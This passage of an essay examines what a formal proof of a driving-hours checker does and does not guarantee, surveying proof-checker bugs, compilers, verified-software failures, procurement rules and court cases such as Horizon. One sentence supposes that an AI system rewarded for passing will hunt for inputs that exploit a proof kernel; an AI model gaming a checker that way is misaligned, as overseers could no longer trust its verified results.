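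### Do decades of debugging make a checker safe?

Guintchev and colleagues argued that people can trust the Rocq proof assistant because it changes little and has been debugged for decades, but Stérin reported seven proofs of False in it.

Their argument still holds for honest work. Thousands of people have used these systems for years, and they would probably have found any bug that ordinary proofs often triggered. People found the faults of 2026 when they set out to construct contradictions. None of the reports includes an example of a well-known theorem that turned out to be false.

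Decades of honest use test a kernel only on the kind of input that honest users produce. The random tests of the tachograph program had the same weakness. An attacker, or an AI system rewarded for passing, will look for inputs that nobody has tried. Here, a few months of searching by capable AI systems revealed more than the years before. Kernels also change more than they used to, and any change can introduce a new bug. The Lean developers are renovating theirs, and Breitner is adjusting con-leche's proof as they go.

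An authority whose own staff wrote the proof of `check_correct` can reasonably rely on a current kernel, the list of axioms and one recheck. The proof is also short enough for a colleague to read, which is a very good defence against tricks. For a long proof from a supplier or an AI agent, the authority should do the full audit and use at least two checkers with different origins.

In either case the authority should keep the source, the exported proof and a record of which version of each checker accepted it. It can then recheck the proof when developers announce a soundness fix. In 2026 it would have had to do so after 22 July, 28 July, 21 August and 14 September. The nanoda checker can check seventeen million lines in less than half an hour, so computing time is no reason to skip rechecking a decision program's proof.

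## From the proved function to the running system

However many checkers accept its proof, `check_correct` is a theorem about a mathematical function, whose numbers have no upper limit and whose lists take up no memory. A police officer who puts a driver card into a roadside reader running the program will see the right answer only if the extraction tool, the compiler, the libraries, the code that reads the card, the operating system and the processor all work, and `check_correct` covers none of these.

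### From Gallina to machine code

Rocq's extraction tool removes the proofs, renames whatever would clash with OCaml's own words, and prints the rest as OCaml code. By default it turns a `nat` into a chain with one link per unit, so a day of 541 minutes becomes a chain of 541 links. A developer who finds this too slow can tell the tool to use OCaml's integers and comparisons instead. Rocq does not check that these replacements behave like the originals. SSReflect's function for "at most" is called `leq`, and the developer might type:

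```
Extract Inlined Constant leq => "(<)".
```

The symbol in quotation marks should have been `(<=)`. In SSReflect, `k < 2` is shorthand for "k + 1 is at most 2", but the running program now checks whether "k + 1 is less than 2". The reader therefore allows one long day a week instead of two, and the driver in week A is fined despite obeying the law. The theorem is still true and its list of axioms is still empty. Testing the finished reader on week A would reveal the mistake immediately.

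Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examine everything that the proof of CompCert, the verified C compiler, leaves to trust. CompCert is a Gallina program that runs as extracted OCaml code. They know of no bug in the extraction tool that could make CompCert produce wrong code, although they think few other large projects have tested the tool. They also show how linking proved code to handwritten OCaml can introduce errors. In their example, a developer declares that an outside function always returns at least 3, but links it to one that returns 0. Rocq accepts a proof that a certain program returns true, but the program returns false when it runs. Listing the proof's axioms would reveal this declaration, because it is an axiom.

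The next components to trust are the OCaml compiler and its runtime, the code that manages memory while a program runs. A developer can avoid both by using CakeML, a verified compiler for a similar language that generates machine code directly. Ghale and colleagues used it for their vote-count checker. Monniaux and Boulmé aren't sure this is always safer. A compiler's model of the processor, and of calls to outside code, is hard to get right, and OCaml has far more users to run into its mistakes.

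Another route goes through C, using tools that translate Gallina into a form that CompCert can compile. CompCert is proved to produce instructions that behave as the C program should, provided that compilation succeeds and the program never does anything whose effect the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. But unproved code does much of the work of reading the source file. The proved part produces only a description of the instructions, which unproved OCaml code prints as text. An assembler and a linker from another supplier then turn the text into an executable file.

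Whether an operation has to be proved correct can depend on where it is carried out. CompCert's proof assumes that division is correct if a processor instruction or a library function performs it. Somebody has to prove the result correct only if CompCert itself breaks the division down into simpler instructions. Monniaux and Boulmé find this slightly paradoxical, but point out that people have probably tested the processor and the library much more than they would test the new instructions.

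Most of the CompCert bugs they list were in the last step, where the OCaml code expands and prints instructions. A version of CompCert for one type of processor printed "and" where the proved part had chosen "not both". Nobody had noticed because programs rarely need that instruction. Another bug made the compiler silently produce wrong code for copying memory on four types of processor. They found no bugs in the proved parts, and none caused by extraction or by axioms about outside code, the two areas academics have concentrated on. A developer with a limited budget should therefore probably test the printing code first.

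The reader also needs an operating system. seL4 is a small, verified core for one, which controls access to the processor and memory. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool verifies the output of the compiler and linker on some processors, so nobody has to trust either of them there. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proofs, still assumes that about 600 lines of handwritten assembly code are correct. It also assumes that the hardware follows its specification, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions. A reader kept on the dashboard of a police van in August may get too hot for that last assumption to hold. The summary on the seL4 site adds assumptions about the code that starts the machine and about direct memory access, which lets a device write to memory without going through the processor.

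A system built from verified layers is not necessarily verified as a whole. Gernot Heiser, who leads the design of seL4, objected to compiling its C code with CompCert, a verified C compiler. The proofs about seL4 are in Isabelle and CompCert's are in Rocq, and he argued that nobody can be certain that both make the same assumptions about what C means. He preferred to compile seL4 with GCC and verify the output.

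### Where verified software has failed

Csmith, the tool whose random programs exposed hundreds of bugs in GCC and LLVM, also found bugs in CompCert. The first serious one made CompCert treat −1 as greater than 1 in a comparison. That bug and five similar ones were in the unproved code that reads C programs. Two others arose because CompCert's model of a processor lacked a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the assembler rejected CompCert's output. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the code that had failed. The Csmith team tested the new version, as it stood in early 2011, for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong code.

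In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which have to stay consistent even if messages get lost or servers crash. The rules for this are hard to program, and the developers had proved that their programs followed them. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, of which eleven were in the interface code between the proved program and the network or disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. They searched for errors in the proved rules for more than eight months and found none. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems, which were much larger and had many more users, included 12 errors in the equivalent rules.

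Several of these bugs could easily occur in a tachograph reader. When a Verdi server restarted, it tried to open the file containing its saved data. If the operating system returned a temporary error, for example because too many files were open, the server treated the file as missing and carried on without the data. A reader that fails to open the driver's record might similarly pass on an empty list. `check 0 [::]` then returns true, as the theorem requires, and the officer sees the driver reported as compliant.

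Another Verdi bug was in code that the extraction tool had produced from a proved function. The function built a list by calling itself, and each call took up memory while it waited for the next one to finish. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of memory and crashed. The proof was correct, but it didn't account for memory limits. `check` doesn't have this problem because calling itself is the last thing it does, so OCaml can reuse the same memory for each day.

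Perhaps the most alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool. If the prover crashed, the tool reported that any program had passed verification, even one that asserted a falsehood. An auditor can test for this in a few minutes by giving the build a version of `check` with the planted bug, `540 <= d`, which it should reject.

### A verified zip program

By 2026, AI agents could write and prove such software largely by themselves. Ten of them built lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. (A program that left the data unchanged would satisfy this too, but lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format.)

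The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that signs of verification wouldn't lead the AI agent, a version of Claude, to give up. The agent ran 16 test programs in parallel for about 19 hours, feeding lean-zip almost 106 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but found two faults elsewhere.

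One bug was in the code that reads zip archives, about which nobody had proved anything. An archive's header gives the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store n bytes, the runtime sets aside 24 + n bytes. If n is the largest 64-bit number, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reads the file into a 23-byte space and overwrites whatever comes after it. Attackers can sometimes use such a fault to take over a program. This one affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, and so potentially any Lean program that reads a file.

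People disagreed about whether this counts as a bug in verified software. Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's developers, wrote that it reminded him of testing CompCert. Someone replied that the problems were in unverified code, and that a missing specification is a failure of validation, not of verification. The reply uses the terms correctly, and the distinction helps a developer identify what to repair, but it makes no difference to an authority whose program has crashed. A benefit office accepts files from the public, and a roadside reader accepts cards from people who may welcome a crash.

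In June, slides from Lean (2026) gave a new version of the theorem, in which the caller sets a maximum size for the decompressed data. This seems a sensible addition because a tiny file can expand into an enormous one, but the new version doesn't cover the code that reads archives.

### The libcrux dispute

Tachographs sign their data digitally, so a reader needs a cryptographic library to check that nobody has altered the record. Libcrux, from the company Cryspen, is a partly verified library of this kind. In late 2025 it turned out to produce wrong results on some types of computer without warning. Symbolic Software (2026), a firm that audits cryptographic software, reported further faults in February and accused the verification community of promising too much.

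In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen that bugs had appeared in platform-specific code and in wrappers around the verified parts, but that nobody had yet found one in the verified code. He compared libcrux with HACL\*, an older library he also worked on, which consists of 135,000 lines generated from proved code and 1,800 lines of unproved C. In nine years, HACL\*'s developers had twice found errors in the specifications, and users had more often found bugs in the unproved C. Bhargavan stressed that libcrux was young, that only some of its modules had proofs, and that people must also trust the compilers and verification tools.

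Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", reports two errors in the specification of an encryption method and one false lemma. One specification error was a wrong rounding constant in the formula for decompressing a number, so at one setting 0 decompressed to 832. The running code used the right constant, so any attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed.

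The proof produced no error because nobody had run it. According to Symbolic Software, the build accepted the relevant modules without checking their proofs. The false lemma stated that 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. The build skipped the module containing this lemma by default because checking it was slow, and none of the project's automatic runs turned the check on. Cryspen's status page still listed that module as fully verified. This is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's statement that every change must pass verification again before it enters the code.

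The two sides also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed repairs and then adopted them, and that Bhargavan's reply left out the most serious faults. One of these was in hpke-rs, a related library, where a message counter could wrap round to zero and repeat a value that must never be used twice. Bhargavan's post doesn't mention hpke-rs. He asks reviewers to be patient and to work constructively with the developers.

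*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) later raised the count to 13 faults, nine in unproved code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, so this isn't an independent judgement, but anyone can inspect the code. He found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, though the two projects differed in how clearly they documented what they had proved and in whether they ran the proofs automatically.

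The two sides' accounts are mostly compatible. The faults that could harm users were in unproved code, as Bhargavan said, and the documentation listed as complete some proofs that the build had skipped. An authority that buys verified software can run the build itself with every proof switched on, so that it doesn't have to rely on either side. It should also ask for a list of the files that have no proof.

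### Fetzer's objection

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine does. A proof can establish how an abstract machine behaves, but only observation can show whether a particular physical machine behaves the same way, and never with certainty. Similarly, arithmetic guarantees that 2 + 2 = 4, but 2 litres of water and 2 litres of alcohol make less than 4 litres of mixture.

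No theorem about `check` can prevent a fault in the reader's memory from changing the tachograph program's result. In binary, 540 and 541 differ only in the last digit. If a fault flips that digit on day 4 of week B, 541 minutes become 540, and the program counts two long days instead of three and clears the driver.

Fetzer was right about that, and people who verify software professionally now publish their assumptions about the hardware. The best reply is that, in practice, a proof narrows where to look for faults, and the record so far suggests that it does so very well.

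| Software | Faults found | Errors of logic in proved code | Where the faults were |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompCert, Csmith's tests | 11 | 0 | Mostly code that reads C programs, and the processor model |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 16 | 0 | Interface code 11, specifications 2, tools 3 |
| lean-zip | 2 | 0 | Archive reader, Lean's runtime |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 13 | Disputed | Unproved code 9, specifications and proofs 4 |

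The zeros are some evidence that the proved code is reliable, because the searches included that code. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for errors in the proved rules, and the agent that tested lean-zip had no information about which parts had proofs. The zeros are still not a guarantee, since they come from only a few projects and a search can miss errors.

This helps more when the unproved part of the system is small. In HACL*, the handwritten C is little more than 1 per cent of the size of the generated code. In `check`, the proved program has nine lines, while the code that reads the card, sorts minutes into days and prints the result might have several thousand. A developer can make the proof matter more by moving as much of that work as possible into Gallina, starting with the division into days and weeks.

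### Correct answers from false records

Even a flawless reader depends on the accuracy of the record. The Regulation defines driving time as recorded time, which, taken literally, means the record can't be wrong. But Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 forbids falsifying records and requires workshops to inspect every tachograph at least once every two years, which would make little sense unless records could be wrong.

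Suppose the driver in week B holds a magnet against the motion sensor for the last ten minutes of day 4, so that the tachograph registers no movement. The record shows 531 minutes instead of 541, and `check` returns true. A defective sensor can also harm an honest driver. If it sends impulses while the lorry stands at a loading dock for ten minutes, the tachograph records a legal day of 535 minutes as a long day of 545.

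Some equipment faults do not matter. If a workshop enters the wrong tyre size, the tachograph miscalculates speed and distance, but the recorded driving time hardly changes because the unit counts the minutes in which the vehicle moves.

A wrong entry by the driver can have a larger effect than a magnet. Suppose he drives for 330 minutes, loads goods for nine hours, and drives for another 330 minutes. He has driven 660 minutes without a daily rest, an hour more than the law ever allows. If he sets the tachograph to "rest" while he loads, the nine hours count as a reduced daily rest. The record then shows two legal days of 330 minutes' driving each.

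In each of these cases the program computes the correct answer for the list it receives, as the theorem guarantees. The digital signature shows that nobody has changed the data since the tachograph signed them, but it doesn't rule out a false record, because the tachograph signs those too.

### Checks outside the proof

Comparison testing, which Amazon uses for Cedar, is the best check on the layers between the function and the screen. The developers create card files covering many weeks, run them through the finished reader, and compare what it displays with what Rocq computes for `legal`. They should test the whole path from the card to the display, because a test of `check` alone would miss a fault in the code that reads the card.

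The tests should also include faults. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tools that duplicated and reordered messages, interrupted writes to disk and produced false operating system errors, among other checks. The tools detected 13 of their 16 bugs. For a tachograph reader, a tester could cut a card file off halfway, repeat a day, fill up the memory, or pull out the card while the reader is still working. In each case, the reader should not report to the officer that the driver complied.

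Input validation can prevent the reader from mistaking a missing record for a clean one. The simplest way is to give the program a third answer:

```
Definition verdict (r : option (list nat)) : option bool :=
  match r with
  | Some w => if is_weeklyDP w then Some (check 0 w) else None
  | None => None
  end.
```

A value of type `option` is either `None` or `Some` with a value inside. If the code that reads the card can't read the record, it passes `None` to `verdict`, which then returns `None`. `verdict` also returns `None` when the list fails the format test. In both cases the officer sees "no result" and has to find out why. The unproved code must still report its own failures correctly, so testers should concentrate on that.

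Counting the labelled minutes provides another check. A week has 10,080 minutes, and each should have a label. If the reader finds only 9,600, eight hours are missing. The driver may have taken out his card, or the reader may have lost part of the file, and either is a reason not to trust the result.

Validation can't detect a false record if the value is plausible, and a day of 531 minutes is as plausible as one of 541. To find false records, somebody has to compare the data with evidence from another source, such as toll records, fuel receipts, delivery notes or satellite positions.

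For example, suppose the record shows a rest from 12.00 to 14.00, but a toll gantry photographed the lorry at 12.05 and another, 160 kilometres away, photographed it at 13.55. At 90 km/h, the usual setting of a lorry's speed limiter, driving that distance takes about 107 minutes, which is most of the recorded rest. A program can search for such contradictions automatically, but it can't determine their cause. The lorry may have travelled on a train, one of the gantries may have misread its number plate, or the driver may have used a magnet to stop the sensor from registering movement. An inspector has to look at each case, and should also check some records at random, because a driver who knows which roads have gantries can avoid them.

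## Accepting a verified system and keeping it open to challenge

An authority that buys the roadside reader has to decide whether it is reliable enough to base accusations on. The word "verified" in a tender isn't enough to decide this, because the supplier may have proved a weak theorem, or a strong theorem about a different program from the one the reader runs. The contract should therefore list what the supplier must hand over for checking.

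French bodies have already written rules of this kind for security products. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and Inria, the national research institute for computer science, set them out in *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021). Coq is Rocq's old name. The Common Criteria are an international standard under which an independent evaluator examines a product and the developer's evidence for its security. According to a workshop presentation, *The use of Coq for Common Criteria Evaluations* (2020), the rules are meant to make proofs easier to read and evaluate.

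| The supplier hands over | Why the authority needs it | What ANSSI and Inria require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification, with the legal source of each clause and a record of each choice of reading | So that a lawyer can compare it with the law | Readable definitions, but nothing about legal sources |
| The main theorems and every definition they use | To know what the supplier proved | Explicit types and brackets, and no reuse of names from the standard library |
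| Axioms and other assumptions | One bad assumption can make the proof worthless | Only logical axioms from Rocq's own library, and evidence that the other assumptions don't contradict each other |
| Versions of the proof assistant, libraries, extraction tool and compiler | To look up known bugs | The version of Rocq, and copies of all outside libraries |
| Source code, proofs and a script that rebuilds and rechecks them | So that anyone can repeat the check | The evaluator rechecks all the compiled proof files |
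| A list of everything that has no proof | To know where to test | No separate list |

The contract should also give the authority the right to publish all of this, and state who repairs the proof after a soundness fix.

### Assumptions that make a proof worthless

ANSSI and Inria divide the unproved statements that `Print Assumptions` lists into logical axioms and hypotheses about the product's surroundings. Suppose the supplier assumes in one file that every recorded week contains a rest of at least 45 hours, and in another that no rest lasts longer than 24. Either assumption might go unnoticed, but they contradict each other, so the supplier could prove anything from them, including that every driver complied. To prevent this, the developer must describe at least one example, however trivial, that satisfies all the hypotheses at once, which is impossible here because no recorded week could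 satisfy both.

Hypotheses can pass this test and still be false. For example, "Every driver card begins with a rest period" is true of many cards but not of a new driver's, so someone who knows the cards also has to read the list of hypotheses.

A faulty definition can do the same damage without appearing on the list:

```
Definition week := { w : list nat | (size w <= 7) && (7 < size w) }.
```

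The author wanted lists of one to seven daily totals but typed 7 instead of 0 in the second condition. No list can have at most seven entries and also more than seven, so every theorem that begins "for every week" is true, whatever follows. ANSSI and Inria require the developer to prove that each new type has at least one element, or to justify in depth why not. A developer who tried to use week A as the element would discover the mistake.

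ANSSI and Inria made a slip in their own example of a consistency check, which represents permissions by numbers. A permission allows an action if its number is at least as large as the action's, and merging two permissions keeps the larger number. They need to prove that if neither permission allows an action, the merged one doesn't either. With permissions 3 and 5 and action 7, this means the larger of 3 and 5 is still below 7. But the statement they print is about two permissions that are both above the action's number. That statement is true, and Rocq would accept a proof of it, but it isn't the one they needed. Version 1.1 of the document, which corrected typographical errors, still contains the slip. An authority should have at least two people read the theorems it accepts.

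The evaluator must look up known critical bugs in the version of Rocq used and recheck the proofs and their libraries with `coqchk`, a small checker that comes with Rocq. If `coqchk` finds an inconsistency, the affected part of the evaluation fails. The evaluator must also review any third-party extension that Rocq loads, because such code can make the kernel accept invalid proofs. The rules predate the proofs of False that Stérin found in Rocq in 2026, so for a proof from an outside supplier the authority should add the audit described in the section on checkers.

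### What the top assurance level demands

ANSSI's slides on product certification list seven Common Criteria assurance levels, from EAL1, "functionally tested", to EAL7, "formally verified design and tested". CLEARSY, which builds formal models for the microelectronics industry, explains in *Common Criteria standard* (2026) that such models are also used in EAL6 evaluations, to provide formal evidence that a product complies with its security policy.

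At EAL7, the developer writes the design and the specification in a formal language and proves that they correspond, but doesn't have to prove the running code correct. Amazon's model of Cedar left a similar gap between the model and the code, which Amazon covers with random tests. An authority that receives an EAL7 certificate should therefore ask how the supplier connected the design to the code. The certificate is also about security, so a certified reader could resist every attack and still put the Sunday night shift in the wrong week.

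ANSSI describes Common Criteria certification as costly and without a time limit, so it is probably excessive for most decision programs. An authority can still use the rules for Rocq without seeking a certificate.

### Who checks what, and how often

This table lists what drivers and the authority must still trust after the proof of the driving-hours program has passed. The two-year interval for workshops comes from Regulation (EU) No 165/2014, and the other intervals are suggestions.

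| What people must trust | Who can check it | How | How often | When the cost returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The specification means what Article 6(1) means | A lawyer and a programmer | Read the definitions, run decided cases | Before acceptance, then yearly against appeals | New law or court ruling |
| The reading chosen for Sunday night is lawful | The responsible official, and finally a court | Examine cases where the readings differ | Before acceptance | New law or court ruling |
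| The kernel and the axioms | Any auditor | List the axioms, recheck the proof | At acceptance and after every soundness fix | New tool version |
| Extraction and compiler | A test laboratory | Compare the finished reader with Rocq | Every release | New tool or device |
| The code that reads cards and displays results | A test laboratory | Run normal and damaged card files | Every release | New law, tool or device |
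| The reader holds the accepted program | The authority's technician | Compare the installed file with the accepted one | At installation, then at random | Every release |
| The reader's hardware | The police officer | Insert a test card with a known result | Every shift | Continuously |
| The tachograph and its sensor | An approved workshop | Inspect and calibrate them | At least every two years | Continuously |
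| The record is honest | An inspector | Compare it with tolls, receipts and delivery notes | A random sample, and any suspicious case | Continuously |
| Someone considered Article 12 and the driver's objections | A supervisor, and finally a court | Read the file | Every contested case, and a yearly sample | Continuously |

The authority pays only once for the right to publish, the tools that generate test cards, and the general theorem, in which the limits are variables. Changing one of those limits requires only a lawyer's approval and another round of laboratory tests. A new generation of tachographs may require new card-reading code but leave the specification unchanged. A new version of Rocq may require work from the specialists but not from the lawyer.

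The proof is expensive to produce but fairly cheap to maintain. Most of the ongoing cost is for inspecting equipment, looking for false records and hearing drivers' objections, and an authority that spends its whole budget on the proof will be unable to pay for this work.

A change in the authority's reading of the law must also satisfy the principle of legitimate expectations, which Guintchev and colleagues mention. Under this principle, public bodies must keep to their earlier practice or justify the change. If the authority has always counted the Sunday shift in the week it ends, it can't install a program that counts the shift in the week it begins without justifying the change.

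### Explaining the software and giving reasons

The theorem `check_correct` is of little use to the driver in week B. It covers every possible list of daily totals, and he wants to know why he has to pay.

Under the principle of motivation, as Guintchev and colleagues describe it, public bodies must tell the person affected the legal grounds for a decision and the facts that made those grounds apply, so that he can understand the decision well enough to contest it. An explanation of how the software works doesn't give him those reasons.

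An explanation of the software might be that the reader adds up driving time between daily rests and reports a breach on the third total above 540 minutes. That is equally true for every driver. Reasons for this driver could look like this:

> You drove for 550 minutes on Monday, 545 on Tuesday and 541 on Thursday. Article 6(1) of Regulation (EC) No 561/2006 allows a driver to exceed 540 minutes in a day at most twice a week. None of these shifts ran past midnight on Sunday. We asked whether you needed the extra time to reach a safe stopping place, which Article 12 permits, and you said you did not.

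A program can fill in the first three sentences from the record and the certificate. The last sentence requires an official to have actually asked. If the program prints that sentence on every notice, it will be false for some drivers, who will lose a defence the law gives them.

The notice should also tell the driver how to obtain his minute-by-minute record, which version of the specification the reader used, and where to object. Without the record, he can't show that the sensor registered movement while he was parked.

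An appeal also has to reach somebody who can overturn the result. Guintchev and colleagues refer to rulings on driving-hours rules from courts in Valladolid, Cambrai and Cologne. A court can reject the authority's reading of Article 6(1) or doubt the record. `check_correct` doesn't answer either objection, so an official who responds to every objection by citing the program's proof has misunderstood what it establishes.

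### The source code of BOSCO

Spanish electricity companies use a ministry program called BOSCO to check whether a customer qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount for vulnerable consumers. The company enters the customer's details and has to follow BOSCO's result, and no official examines the case.

Civio, a non-profit that monitors public institutions, requested the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted it the technical specification and the test results but refused the code, and two courts upheld the refusal. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the second court relied on a claim in a government report that people who knew the code could attack the ministry's systems, mine cryptocurrency on them and even reach tax data.

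Spain's Supreme Court overruled both courts on 11 September 2025. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) accepts that the state owns the copyright in BOSCO, but gives this little weight because the state wrote the program for a public purpose and can require Civio to keep the code confidential. The government's experts had argued that disclosure makes any application's weaknesses more serious. The court replied that this argument applies to every program, so accepting it would eliminate the right of access, and that outside readers can also help find and repair weaknesses.

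The court also held that a functional explanation of BOSCO is not enough, because nobody can use it to check exactly whether the program's instructions follow the regulations. It criticised BOSCO for refusing people without giving reasons. The lack of reasons makes it harder for them to complain and for anyone to detect errors, and automation multiplies those errors.

According to Civio's *Management Report 2025*, the government had still not delivered the code by the end of that year.

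A published proof would have weakened the argument about security. To prove the decision correct, a developer would normally separate the function that makes it from the code that queries the tax office's database. The ministry could have published that function, its specification and the proof, and kept the rest closed. Civio had asked, as a fallback, for only the part of the code that makes the decision. The specification alone would have been another functional explanation. The proof would let an outsider confirm that the function does what the specification requires.

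But a proof might not have prevented the wrong refusals. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* says Civio discovered significant errors in BOSCO in 2019, and in court Civio mentioned widows whom the program had refused and a consent requirement for large families with no basis in the regulations. If the specification contained the same mistakes, a program proved to meet it would have made them too. To find them, somebody would have had to run a widow's case through the program or compare the specification with the decree, and publication would at least have made that possible. The widow would still have received a refusal without reasons, and she would have had to trust that the ministry's server was running the published function.

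### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

A much graver dispute arose in England because criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that section on the Law Commission's advice, leaving the presumption in place.

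Horizon is the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office's branches. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the person who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on its data. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the branch knowing. In one case, the bug known as Dalmellington caused Horizon to record a single £8,000 transfer four times when a user whose screen had frozen kept pressing Enter. This produced a shortfall of £24,000.

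In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the rest with the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. The Act deals with past convictions and doesn't change the presumption that computers work correctly. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on whether to change it from January to April 2025. Anyone who plans to use a reader's output in an English court should have a lawyer check what has changed since.

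The presumption is misleading even for software that is nearly always right. Suppose an accounting program creates a false shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000, and dishonest managers cause real ones equally often. The program is correct for 99.99 per cent of accounts, but half of the shortfalls are its own mistakes. Prosecutors see only the accounts with shortfalls, so a jury can infer very little about the accused from the program's general accuracy. The accused also needs evidence of a fault to displace the presumption, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

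An attempt to prove that the software records each transfer at most once could have exposed the Dalmellington bug, because the proof would have failed at the repeated key press, provided that the model included it. But such a theorem would not cover changes that staff make to the accounts afterwards. An honest list of what was unproven would have included remote access, and a defence lawyer with that list would have known to ask who had used it.

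A proof might also have made the trials worse, because a prosecutor could have told the jury that mathematicians had verified the accounts, when the theorem covered only the program's arithmetic. A court should therefore treat a proof as evidence about the proved function, and ask for separate evidence about everything else in the table above. For the driving-hours system, the authority should log every fault reported in the reader and give the log to any driver who disputes a result.

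### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets special requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and most systems that assess creditworthiness.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. For certain decisions, Article 86 gives the people affected a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

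The Act doesn't mention formal proof. Article 17 requires providers to have procedures for "design verification" but lets them choose the method. A proof of robustness, or of a hard limit such as `capped_ok`, could support a provider's case under Article 15. It would contribute little under Article 14, which is about what people can understand and do.

These duties were due to apply to benefits and credit from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

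Neither `check` nor BOSCO is likely to fall under them, because a recital excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. The EU's data protection law can still apply. The Tribunal Supremo notes that in November 2024 the Spanish data protection agency classified BOSCO as making fully automated decisions about individuals. People subject to such decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, which the court distinguishes from a right to the source code.

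From December 2027, a learned model that scores benefit applicants will have to meet an EU standard of accuracy. A conventional program probably won't, even if it wrongly refuses thousands of applicants, so an authority that wants it to meet the same standard has to require that in the contract.
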